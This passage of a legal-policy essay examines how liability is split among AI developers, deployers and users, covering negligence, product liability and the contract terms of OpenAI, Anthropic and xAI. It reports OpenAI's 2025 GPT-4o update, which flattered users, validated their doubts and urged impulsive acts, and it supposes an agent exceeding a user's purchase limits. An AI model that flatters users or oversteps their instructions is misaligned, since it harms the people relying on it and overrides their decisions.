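# Control Without Responsibility Among AI Developers, Deployers and Users

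## The AI supply chain and how liability law treats control

Control without responsibility means having the power to prevent a harm without a matching duty to pay for it. In artificial intelligence, it arises from an ordinary commercial arrangement. A company trains a model, keeps it on servers and sells access over the internet. It can alter the model, forbid some uses or cut off a customer, while its contracts place much of the cost of any harm on the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. The arrangement is older than AI. Callaci's *Control without Responsibility* describes how franchise chains of the 1960s and 1970s used contract terms on prices and suppliers to govern their outlets without owning them or directly employing their workers.

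Courts sometimes accept a gap between control and responsibility and sometimes close it. To see why, it helps to know where each party sits in the AI supply chain and which legal rules apply to them.

### From the developer to the patient

Few AI products come from one firm. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They call one organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". They argue that resources and control concentrate at the top of the network, while use and risk spread at the bottom.

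Most liability disputes concern a small part of that network. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses it in a product, service or decision, and the user operates the result. A cloud company often resells the developer's model to the deployer.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. It does not train a model itself. It opens an account with a cloud company that resells a developer's model, and its software sends each question to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can have ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot answers yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and two days later she is in hospital.

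The developer knows the most about the model but the least about her. It can retrain the model, add a filter for drug questions or withdraw the version, and it may have found in testing that the model misses drug interactions. It may never have heard of the clinic, because the clinic's account is with the reseller. The reseller can suspend that account and decide which versions of the model to offer. If the reseller runs the servers, it could also record the traffic, but settings and contracts determine whether it does and whether the developer sees any of it.

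The clinic writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that its software sends with every question. It also decides whether a nurse checks the replies and what the web page tells patients. It can read its own transcripts, but it may not be able to read every system prompt in use. As *Position is Power* (2025) points out, each organisation in a chain can add one, and deployers and users will often be unaware of those added by others. The patient sees a text box, controls the wording of her question, and can ring a pharmacist.

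*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with Microsoft funding, finds the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. Developers know how their models fail but not how others will use them. Deployers know what they use the models for but may not know how the models fail, so nobody has all the information. This is partly due to commercial secrecy, but some risks also arise only when the choices of developers and deployers combine. Suppose an update by the developer made replies slightly shorter, and the clinic's prompt asked for brief, reassuring answers. Either might have been harmless alone, but together they removed the warning about bleeding.

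According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), software for a single task posed less of a problem because the developer and deployer often built it together and could both foresee the harms. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further from the eventual injury but still has some power to prevent it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some dangers, such as the generation of prohibited content, are handled more reliably once, in the model, than by overlapping safeguards in every product that uses it.

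### Four kinds of retained control

Retained control is the power to change, monitor, restrict or withdraw a system after supplying it. A company may hold one of these powers without the others.

Control over behaviour is the most direct form. When the developer retrains the model, changes its filters or replaces one version with another, the clinic's chatbot answers differently the next morning. Control over permitted uses works through a usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden and restricted uses, which customers accept by contract. A rule against giving medical advice without a professional's review doesn't change the software, so it works only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it.

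Control over access is the power to suspend a customer or withdraw a model. Using it also takes the service away from patients who were getting good answers. Control over information about use consists of logs, monitoring and the right to inspect them. It does not prevent harm by itself, but a developer without it has little idea when to use its other powers, and an injured person may need the same logs to prove a case.

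Legal writers considered powers of this kind well before chatbots. *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Smith, 2013), which is mainly about connected cars, argued that sellers' growing information about, access to and control over their products could significantly expand their obligations, including after the sale. Crootof (2019) was more pessimistic about internet-connected devices, arguing that contract clauses limited what buyers could recover and that a contractual notice that the company might interfere remotely blocked ordinary injury suits. The two views are compatible because Smith described what the law could do with retained control, while Crootof described what it was likely to do.

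### Which rules reach which party

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in England must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. She does not need a contract with the defendant. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that in American law, too, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

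The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by senior technology barristers, gives the fullest recent guidance on how far up the chain the duty goes, though it does not bind judges. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce thinks the maker of a narrow tool may well owe a duty, while the developer of a general-purpose model probably owes none for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. However, Pinsent Masons quote another passage saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Liability therefore depends mostly on foreseeability. In the clinic's case, the developer could hardly call a question about painkillers unforeseeable, but it could still reply that the clinic gave patients the chatbot without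 testing it on drug interactions.

Retaining control can help create a duty of care. In the taskforce's view, a company that has pushed out updates to deal with risks of harm is more likely to have assumed such a duty. The taskforce cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who actively updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. A company might therefore look safer in court if it never fixed anything. A&O Shearman answer that withholding updates makes an injury more likely, and would be a breach if a court found a duty anyway. That should persuade a firm that expects to owe a duty, but it is a weaker reason for a firm with a good chance of owing none.

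Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another committed, usually an employer for an employee. An employer is vicariously liable for a nurse who carelessly copies a chatbot's answer into a letter, but not for the chatbot itself, because AI is not a legal person (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

The clinic may still be liable. English law places some bodies, including hospitals and schools, under a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for work they hand to others. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Deka Chambers, 2026) explains that if a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it took on.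 A&O Shearman add that the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps. It would then have recourse, a right to recover some or all of the money from others in the chain, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) warn in *New tech old law part 2* that its contract with the developer may limit or block the claim. A clinic under the same duty would have to pay the patient first, even though it could not retrain the model.

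Product liability falls on those who make or sell a defective product, and American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a server loading a corrupted copy of the model. A design defect is a danger in the design itself that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A model trained so heavily to please that it agrees with whatever the patient hopes might qualify. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate notice, such as a failure to warn that the model is unreliable on drug combinations. Liability may be strict, meaning that even a careful maker is liable, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that the standards are mixed and vary by state.

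These rules fit a rented model badly. In Britain, Whittaker writes, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only inside a physical product, and the Law Commission plans to review that limit. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) observes that the doctrine also assumes a defect that existed when the product left the manufacturer, and a model on the developer's servers never quite leaves. The developer may have changed it between the day the clinic signed up and the evening the patient asked her question.

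More than one of these claims may succeed. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, which must then pursue the others, though many American states have cut this rule back. She still has to connect each defendant to the injury. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If it took both the shorter replies and the reassuring prompt to remove the warning, each change passes that test, because the warning would have stayed if either had been absent. If either change would have been enough by itself, neither passes, because each company can say that the harm would have happened anyway. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe another approach in English law for cases where several wrongdoers caused the harm but no single one was a but-for cause. Courts ask whether each contributed materially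 to the damage, and have done so mostly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* objects that working out each party's share is hard when separate companies supplied the data, trained the model, adapted it and deployed it. That is true, but where joint and several liability applies, the difficulty falls mainly on the companies, which have to divide the damages among themselves.

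### What a contract can move

Businesses in the chain divide much of the liability between themselves in advance, mainly through indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages when an outsider sues it. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Both bind only those who agree to them, so the clinic and the developer can divide a loss between themselves but cannot waive the claim of a patient who hasn't agreed.

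To illustrate the effect of the clauses, suppose a court awards the patient $400,000 against the developer and the clinic jointly, and assigns three quarters of the responsibility to the developer. Assume also that courts enforce the clauses as written and that there are no legal costs.

| Terms between clinic and developer | Patient receives | Clinic bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
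| Clinic can recover at most $12,000 from developer; patient collects from clinic | $400,000 | $388,000 | $12,000 |
| Clinic indemnifies developer; patient collects from developer | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Clinic indemnifies developer but has no money; patient collects from developer | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

The patient's column stays the same. The indemnity changes only who bears the final cost, and only while the clinic can pay. If the clinic alone were liable and had no money, the patient would be worse off, and no clause between the companies would help her.

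When a patient clicks "I agree" before chatting, the terms on the screen may bind her to some extent. But under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A firm in the middle of the chain can therefore be unable to pass a loss up or down it, a position A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle".

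### When a gap is defensible

Still, a liability rule can separate control from payment without being a bad rule. The California Supreme Court considered such a gap in a case about an electrical injury. Qualcomm, the chip company, hired a contractor to inspect equipment on its San Diego campus. Qualcomm's staff shut down one circuit and told the contractor's president that others were still live. After they left, the president told a worker to uncover a live circuit but didn't warn the rest of the team. Martin Sandoval, a parts specialist working with them, approached it with a metal tape measure and suffered third-degree burns over about a third of his body. A jury put 46 per cent of the fault on Qualcomm.

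*Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (Cuéllar, 2021) overturned the verdict against Qualcomm. A company that hires a contractor presumptively delegates the duty to keep the contractor's workers safe, since the contractor controls the job and usually knows it better. The company keeps that duty if it conceals a hazard, or if it retains control and exercises it in a way that affirmatively contributes to the injury. Being able to prevent the accident is not enough. By analogy, a developer whose update broke the drug warnings is more exposed to liability than one that could have added a filter and did not.

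The opinion also describes a limit to this reasoning. Workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, generally covers people in Sandoval's position. When the victim is an unrelated third party, Cuéllar wrote, courts have cared most about compensation and have preferred to leave the loss with whoever the work was meant to benefit. The patient is closer to that third party than to Sandoval, though that preference would place the loss first on the clinic, which commissioned the chatbot, and only then on the developer.

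Information matters too. Reed and colleagues object to loading the whole burden onto any single party, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. A developer that cannot see the clinic's traffic has the power to add a warning and perhaps no way of knowing that one is needed. The gap is much harder to defend when one company had both the power and the knowledge, and somebody with neither paid. Whether a given case is of that kind turns on four questions:

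1. **Who could change the system?** The date that matters is the date of the injury, which may be long after the sale. It also matters whether anyone had actually used the power.
2. **Who could see how people were using it?** A contractual right to inspect logs is different from a habit of reading them.
3. **What were the terms of the contract?** This includes who signed it, since a clause that governs the clinic may have no hold on the patient.
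4. **Who paid?** The party that the patient sues may pass the bill to an insurer or to another company in the chain. If no claim succeeds, the patient has paid.

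## The contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

A business that buys access to a model online usually accepts the developer's standard terms. If the clinic dropped its reseller and opened an account directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, it would find the two companies' terms mostly alike. They differ mainly over when the clinic must pay for a lawsuit against the developer, and in a single case that difference could cost the clinic far more than it has ever spent on the model.

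OpenAI has revised its terms several times. The *New OpenAI Services Agreement* took effect on 31 May 2025, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026. The sentences ConductAtlas quotes from its August 2026 copy, on matters such as ownership of outputs and indirect damages, match the May 2025 text. However, the quoted sentences do not include the customer's indemnity clause, and ConductAtlas logged changes to five sentences in June 2026, so a customer signing today should check the current wording of that clause.

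### Responsibility for outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic both make the customer responsible for what the model produces. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its users do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to evaluate the outputs and decide whether a person should review them first. They also require the customer to tell users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

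For the clinic, that duty means putting a notice beside the chatbot. This might have sent the patient on warfarin to a pharmacist. But the chatbot exists to answer questions about medicines, so patients may reasonably ignore the notice.

OpenAI has further rules for particular products and uses, which override the main agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that customers must comply with the laws that apply to medical use. Clinicians who use its healthcare version of ChatGPT must verify the information and exercise their own judgment. Because "not intended" is weaker than "forbidden", a clinic that uses the model to answer drug questions does not obviously break the contract, but the wording gives OpenAI an argument that the clinic was the one that chose to use the model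 this way.

There is a good case for making the clinic evaluate the outputs, since it knows its patients and the developer doesn't. Making the clinic solely responsible is harder to justify when the developer can change the model afterwards, because even thorough tests may not apply to the new version.

### Changes and suspension

OpenAI may update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. In the clinic's case, the developer's update only made replies slightly shorter. That would probably not count as a material reduction, so the clinic might receive no email. Anthropic's terms have no matching clause. Under them, Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of changes to prices and to the terms, and disclaims any promise of uninterrupted service.

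OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their contracts without the customer's signature. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or at once if it is responding to a change in the law. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice if, in its sole judgment, a change materially affects the customer, and it treats continued use as acceptance. Most later changes do not apply to an order form that a customer has negotiated and signed with OpenAI.

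OpenAI has broad powers to suspend a customer's access. It may do so when the law requires it, when the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when there is a "security emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm, or in liability for OpenAI or a third party. OpenAI agrees to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly.

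Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes there is an attack on the service or a breach of its usage policy, if serving the customer would materially raise its costs, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. It accepts no liability for what the customer loses because of the suspension. Anthropic can end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, and the customer can end it at any time.

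These clauses give each developer power without obliging it to act for the clinic or its patients. OpenAI expressly declines to promise that it will correct defects. It also bars outsiders from enforcing the agreement, so a patient could not sue for breach even if the agreement contained such a promise.

The imbalance is clearest in OpenAI's terms for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Between OpenAI and the builder, the builder alone is responsible for any output based on the builder's instructions and files. But OpenAI supplies the underlying model, which the builder cannot change, and may remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice.

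### Warranties and the twelve-month cap

OpenAI's only promise about performance is that its services will match its documentation in all material respects when the customer uses them as agreed. Otherwise it supplies them "as is" and does not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic makes no promise about performance and warrants little more than its authority to enter the contract.

Even if the clinic establishes a breach, both contracts generally cap what either side can recover at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Both also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. These limits formally apply to both sides, but they restrict the customer more. A customer's losses from a malfunctioning model are far more likely to exceed the cap than a developer's main claim, which is for unpaid bills. OpenAI's cap does not apply to payment of those bills.

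OpenAI lifts its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic makes no such exception and applies its cap to negligence and strict product liability "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". A customer with evidence that OpenAI knew of a serious danger and did nothing could therefore seek more than its fees under the contract itself. An Anthropic customer with the same evidence would have to persuade an arbitrator that the law overrides the cap, as some laws do.

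That decision would probably be confidential in practice, or at least hard to find. Both companies send most disputes with business customers to binding arbitration, where a private decision-maker chosen under agreed rules settles them. Courts are therefore likely to publish few judgments interpreting the clauses, which leaves later customers with little guidance when a clause is unclear.

### Who indemnifies whom

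Both developers do give customers valuable protection against intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend a paying customer and cover a judgment if a third party alleges that authorised use of the service, or an output from it, infringes intellectual property rights. The promise also covers the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI makes a similar promise about its services and extends it to outputs for API and enterprise customers.

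OpenAI withdraws protection if, for example, the customer knew that an output was likely to infringe, or switched off a relevant filter. It also excludes outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, which could rule out much ordinary business use. Anthropic has comparable exclusions. Neither company promises to indemnify customers for bodily injury, defamation or discrimination.

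The two contracts differ in what the customer must indemnify. OpenAI's customer must indemnify it for outsiders' claims related to a breach of the agreement, the customer's own applications, or the customer's content. The clinic's chatbot is an application, so the clinic must indemnify OpenAI for a patient's claim about it even if the clinic has followed every rule. "Content" includes both inputs and outputs. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, which the 2025 agreement replaced, the content part of the indemnity covered only inputs. The change may have mattered little to businesses with applications, which the older terms already included, but it is more important for a business whose staff simply use ChatGPT.

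Anthropic's customers must indemnify it for claims related to their inputs or other data, and for use that breaches the usage policy, certain product-specific terms or a short list of restrictions, such as those against reverse engineering the service or building a competing model. The indemnity clause does not list customers' applications or the model's outputs.

It is unclear how much narrower this is. A chatbot's answer always responds to an input, so a developer could argue that a claim about bad advice is "related to" the patient's question, which is an input from one of the customer's users. That reading would make Anthropic's indemnity nearly as broad as OpenAI's. The more natural reading is that it covers claims about the input itself, such as a complaint that the clinic uploaded someone's medical records without permission. If Anthropic had wanted an indemnity for everything the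 model produces, it could have listed outputs, as OpenAI did, but the wording is ambiguous enough that the parties could still have an expensive dispute over it.

The companies also treat their own fault differently. Anthropic's indemnities do not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from the protected party's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. A customer could use that exception to resist paying for a harm that Anthropic had partly caused, although it is debatable whether ordinary negligence counts as a "violation of law". OpenAI's customer indemnity has no comparable exception. California law governs both contracts for American customers, and California courts have been reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a party's own active negligence, so a clinic might owe less than the text appears to require.

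The party that must pay under an indemnity ordinarily also controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers and the settlement talks, although the indemnified party can refuse some settlements. If a patient sued OpenAI over the design of its model, the clinic could have to direct and fund a defence on technical matters that only OpenAI understands. OpenAI might prefer to keep control and forgo the indemnity, at least when the customer has little money.

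### A $2 million judgment against a $50,000 customer

Suppose a deployer paid its developer $50,000 in fees over the past year, and a court awards an injured patient $2 million. Assume that the developer was at most ordinarily negligent, that the deployer can pay, and that arbitrators and courts enforce the clauses as written. Ignore legal costs and any right to contribution outside the contract. The outcome depends on whom the patient sued and, in one case, on whether the deployer's use broke the usage policy.

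If the judgment is against the deployer, neither developer owes it an indemnity, because the claim does not concern intellectual property. The deployer can recover money only if it proves that the developer broke the contract, and then at most $50,000. It would probably struggle to recover even that, because the developer promised very little about performance and would probably argue that the money owed to the patient is an excluded indirect loss.

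A judgment against the developer triggers the deployer's duty to indemnify it. Neither contract's liability cap applies to indemnities, so the deployer could owe more than its fees.

| Judgment against | Usage policy | Outcome under OpenAI's May 2025 terms | Outcome under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Followed or broken | Deployer bears at least $1.95 million | Deployer bears at least $1.95 million |
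| Developer | Followed | Deployer bears $2 million | Developer bears $2 million, unless the claim is "related to" inputs |
| Developer | Broken, and the claim relates to the breach | Deployer bears $2 million | Deployer bears $2 million, less any part due to Anthropic's own violation of law or contract |

Under OpenAI's terms, the same party therefore pays whether or not the deployer follows the usage policy, as long as the claim concerns the deployer's application. The deployer still has good reasons to follow the policy, including that OpenAI could suspend it otherwise and that compliance might prevent the injury. Under the natural reading of Anthropic's terms, compliance could save the deployer the full $2 million when the patient sues the developer. This gives the deployer a direct financial reason to follow the policy and leaves Anthropic with a reason to make the model safer for customers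 who do.

However, Anthropic writes the policy and can change it on 30 days' notice. A developer in that position can widen the indemnity by adding a rule. For instance, if it required a qualified professional to review every medical answer, few automated health chatbots would comply, and deployers would be responsible for most claims about them. The rule would make patients safer only if deployers hired the reviewers.

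If the $2 million judgment were instead for copyright infringement because the model reproduced a protected work, and none of the exclusions applied, either developer would pay the whole sum for a customer whose fees were $50,000. The fees and the judgment are the same as before, so the size of the loss relative to the fee cannot by itself explain why the deployer bears the cost of an injury.

### Terms for a government buyer

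OpenAI has accepted different terms for at least one class of customer, US government buyers. The version approved for them on 30 April 2026 omits the customer's indemnity and removes the cap on liability for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI may suspend an agency when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, but no longer for a policy violation alone. If it discontinues a service, it must refund the unused part of the fees.

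In the example, OpenAI would now have to pay any judgment against it. An agency that had to pay a patient could seek more than $50,000 from OpenAI if OpenAI's negligence had caused the injury, though it would still need a valid claim. The agency remains solely responsible for its use of the outputs.

This is good evidence that OpenAI can do business without the standard clauses, but weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could negotiate them away. American agencies generally may not sign open-ended indemnities, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not provided. OpenAI therefore had to drop the indemnity clause to make the sale, but no such law protects the clinic. A large hospital group might still get better terms, since OpenAI lets a signed order form override the standard agreement, and Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign.

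### What ordinary users agree to

People who use AI tools themselves accept different terms, which often protect them less. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 tools, drawn from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI web products and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two people coded each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved disagreements. They excluded several business products whose suppliers rely heavily on private contracts, so the results mostly describe terms that people accept by clicking.

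| Clause | Tools with the clause, out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User indemnifies provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| User gives up negligence claims or assumes the risk | 73 | 84.9% |
| Provider excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| One party can change the terms without the other's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| Fixed sum or cap on damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Whole categories of damages excluded | 83 | 96.5% |

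The indemnities cover much more than misconduct. Sixty-four of the 75 apply when the user breaches the terms, and 60 apply to use of the service generally. Only ten specifically mention AI-generated output, but a clause about general use could also cover it. In return, just two providers promised to indemnify users for copyright claims over the system's output. Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic get that protection as standard, but individuals, who are least able to afford a copyright suit, usually do not.

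Newman and Sawicki compare these users to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a collision. The comparison works best where the provider controls the cause of the infringement. For instance, a system's design determines how long it stores a user's input, which may determine whether it has made an infringing copy. Of the 72 sets of terms that require users to make formal promises, half include a promise not to infringe anyone's rights when using the service. Because the same prompt can produce different results, users may not be able to tell in advance whether they will keep that promise.

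Some of the caps are very low. In 24 sets of terms, the limit is whatever the user has paid, which is nothing for a free account. Another 41 combine the amount paid with a fixed sum. Adobe Firefly, an image generator, uses the greater of $100 and three months' payments. Seven tools use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500. A person with a serious injury would have little reason to bring a case for such a small amount, even if it were certain to succeed.

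The 84.9 per cent figure for negligence covers both clauses that disclaim all liability outright and statements that people use the service at their own risk. Newman and Sawicki cite the consumer terms for Anthropic's Claude as an example of the second, milder wording. A court might not treat that wording as giving up a claim for careless design, so the figure is better read as the share of providers that tried to discourage or block negligence claims than as the share that succeeded.

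Not all the findings are bad for users. Just under 55 per cent of the terms require arbitration, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier survey of online contracts in other sectors. Most of those arbitration clauses leave some disputes to the courts, usually small claims or intellectual property disputes. But even an unenforceable clause can lead an injured person who reads it to give up.

Any description of these contracts may go out of date because the terms can change. In 76 of the 86 cases, the contract expressly gave the power to change them to the provider and not to the user. Newman and Sawicki found no meaningful notice requirement in 47. Some providers give notice only by changing the date at the top of a web page, which almost nobody will check.

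### When the software acts for the user

An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as produce text, such as sending a message, making a booking or buying something. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf and for the content the agents share. Users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and provide oversight that fits the possible consequences. They are also responsible for purchases, and must monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment company.

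Much of this is sensible. A user who gives an agent a credit card and tells it to "sort out the holiday" has created a risk that OpenAI could not have assessed. But the clause does not clearly distinguish an agent that follows bad instructions from one that departs from good ones. If a user asks for one refundable ticket and the agent buys four non-refundable ones, the agent has exceeded a proper limit set by the user. The user might argue from the words "on your behalf" that the extra tickets fall outside the clause. OpenAI could reply that the user should have reviewed the purchase.

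Reviewing each action also removes much of the reason for having an agent. People can realistically check less as they delegate more, but OpenAI's terms leave their responsibility unchanged. If an agent sends a defamatory message about someone to their employer, the victim, who never agreed to those terms, can still try to hold OpenAI liable. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of autonomous acts would support such a claim.

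### The case for the developers' terms

The contracts explain only briefly why they assign risk as they do. Anthropic has its customers agree that both sides relied on the liability limits, which form "an essential basis of the bargain". This means that the price was set on the assumption that liability is capped. It is plausible that a large customer with lawyers relied on the limits, but less so that a clinic that clicked through the terms did. Still, a developer that accepted more liability would presumably charge more.

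The most convincing argument is that customers choose how to use the model. OpenAI's agent terms start from the premise that the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give. The same model may draft a birthday message for one customer and advise a patient on warfarin for another, a clinic. A developer equally responsible for both uses would either raise everyone's prices or forbid the riskier use, even for customers who handle it well. This supports making the clinic responsible for its prompt, its staffing and its decision to offer drug advice. It gives much less support to making the clinic indemnify the developer for a fault in the model, which the clinic did not choose and cannot repair.

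Developers can also point out that their fees are small compared with the possible losses. A $2 million judgment equals forty years of fees from the $50,000 customer. But the deployer faces the same loss, often with less money, and the developer can spread it across many customers. If one such customer in a thousand caused a $2 million loss each year, the average cost would be $2,000 per customer, or 4 per cent of fees.

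A flat charge would make careful customers subsidise careless ones, but a developer that knows little about how its customers use the model cannot easily charge them different prices. Copyright risk may be easier to cover because much of it comes from the developer's own training data, and the developer can limit what customers add to it by setting conditions, such as keeping filters switched on.

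If someone deliberately works around a safeguard to produce something harmful, it is reasonable for that person to bear the cost, and Newman and Sawicki accept that making the provider pay may be unfair. Anthropic's indemnity for breaches of its usage policy fits this argument fairly well, although it also covers accidental breaches. An indemnity triggered by any use of the service does not fit it, because it applies equally to someone who evaded a filter and someone who asked an ordinary question.

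xAI, the developer of the Grok model, has taken the argument about misuse to court. Facing lawsuits over sexual images that people had made with Grok, it sued a user in July 2026. A suit of this kind can put the blame on a person who did wrong, and it may deter others. It is unlikely to raise much money, since few individuals could repay what a company might owe to a large number of victims. Nor can it settle the victims' own claims. Most people who appear in such images did not ask for them, and whatever the user promised xAI, a court can still ask whether the company should have stopped its model from making them.

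## What developers can change or forbid after release

A developer can have a contractual right to restrict how its model is used but no practical way to enforce it. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. In 2026 Anthropic's contract terms prohibited two military uses of its model Claude, but Anthropic could not see whether the US Defense Department complied, and could not have switched the model off if it had not. The two companies' control differed mostly because their models ran in different places.

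### How a faulty update passed testing

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff make an update by first training the model on examples of good answers. They then have it answer prompts and score the results with several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

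OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its users. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

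The clinic's chatbot also failed because of a combination of changes, but those changes came from two organisations. OpenAI made all the changes in this case, and nobody else could have tested the combination before release.

OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test that could block a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

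A claimant in a negligence case would certainly quote the testers, though their unease about the model's tone was not a warning that somebody would get hurt. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it, which would probably help her more. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it is credible about the missed signs because a company has little reason to invent them. It does not measure the harm to users, which courts are now considering in lawsuits over deaths linked to GPT-4o.

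### How quickly OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flawed model for five days.

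Few manufacturers could replace every copy of a product that fast. But the same speed had spread the fault to every user in two days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a person who found the chatbot unusually supportive that weekend had no particular reason to suspect the software.

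Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API had more choice. Willison (2025) points out in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT ran a custom version of the model. API customers could select a variant that followed the one in ChatGPT or a dated version that OpenAI did not change. A clinic on a dated version would have avoided the April fault but missed any later improvement in how the model handled drug questions. This choice gives deployers some control, so a clinic that stays on an old version when the developer offers a safer one can no longer argue that only the developer could have prevented the injury.

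### The retirement of GPT-4o

A customer can keep a fixed version only for as long as OpenAI supports it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat. It emails customers who are using the model. It can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. That is sensible, but a clinic that has carefully tested one version may then have to test another in a hurry.

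VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one such notice, which covered the variant that tracked the version in ChatGPT. The dated versions stayed available. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it said the API was not changing for the time being.

OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The customers with the most to lose from a sudden change generally got more time than individuals who had come to rely on the model for personal advice.

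In 2026, OpenAI tried for the second time to retire GPT-4o. It had withdrawn the model in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had grown attached to the model, partly because it was so eager to please. By early 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

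OpenAI could technically withdraw GPT-4o at any time, but doing so was expensive because customers would cancel their subscriptions. Some of them wanted the same trait that had worried its staff. A developer in this position has to weigh the certain loss of subscriptions against possible injuries, which it will pay for only if the law makes it liable.

### What the Pentagon demanded

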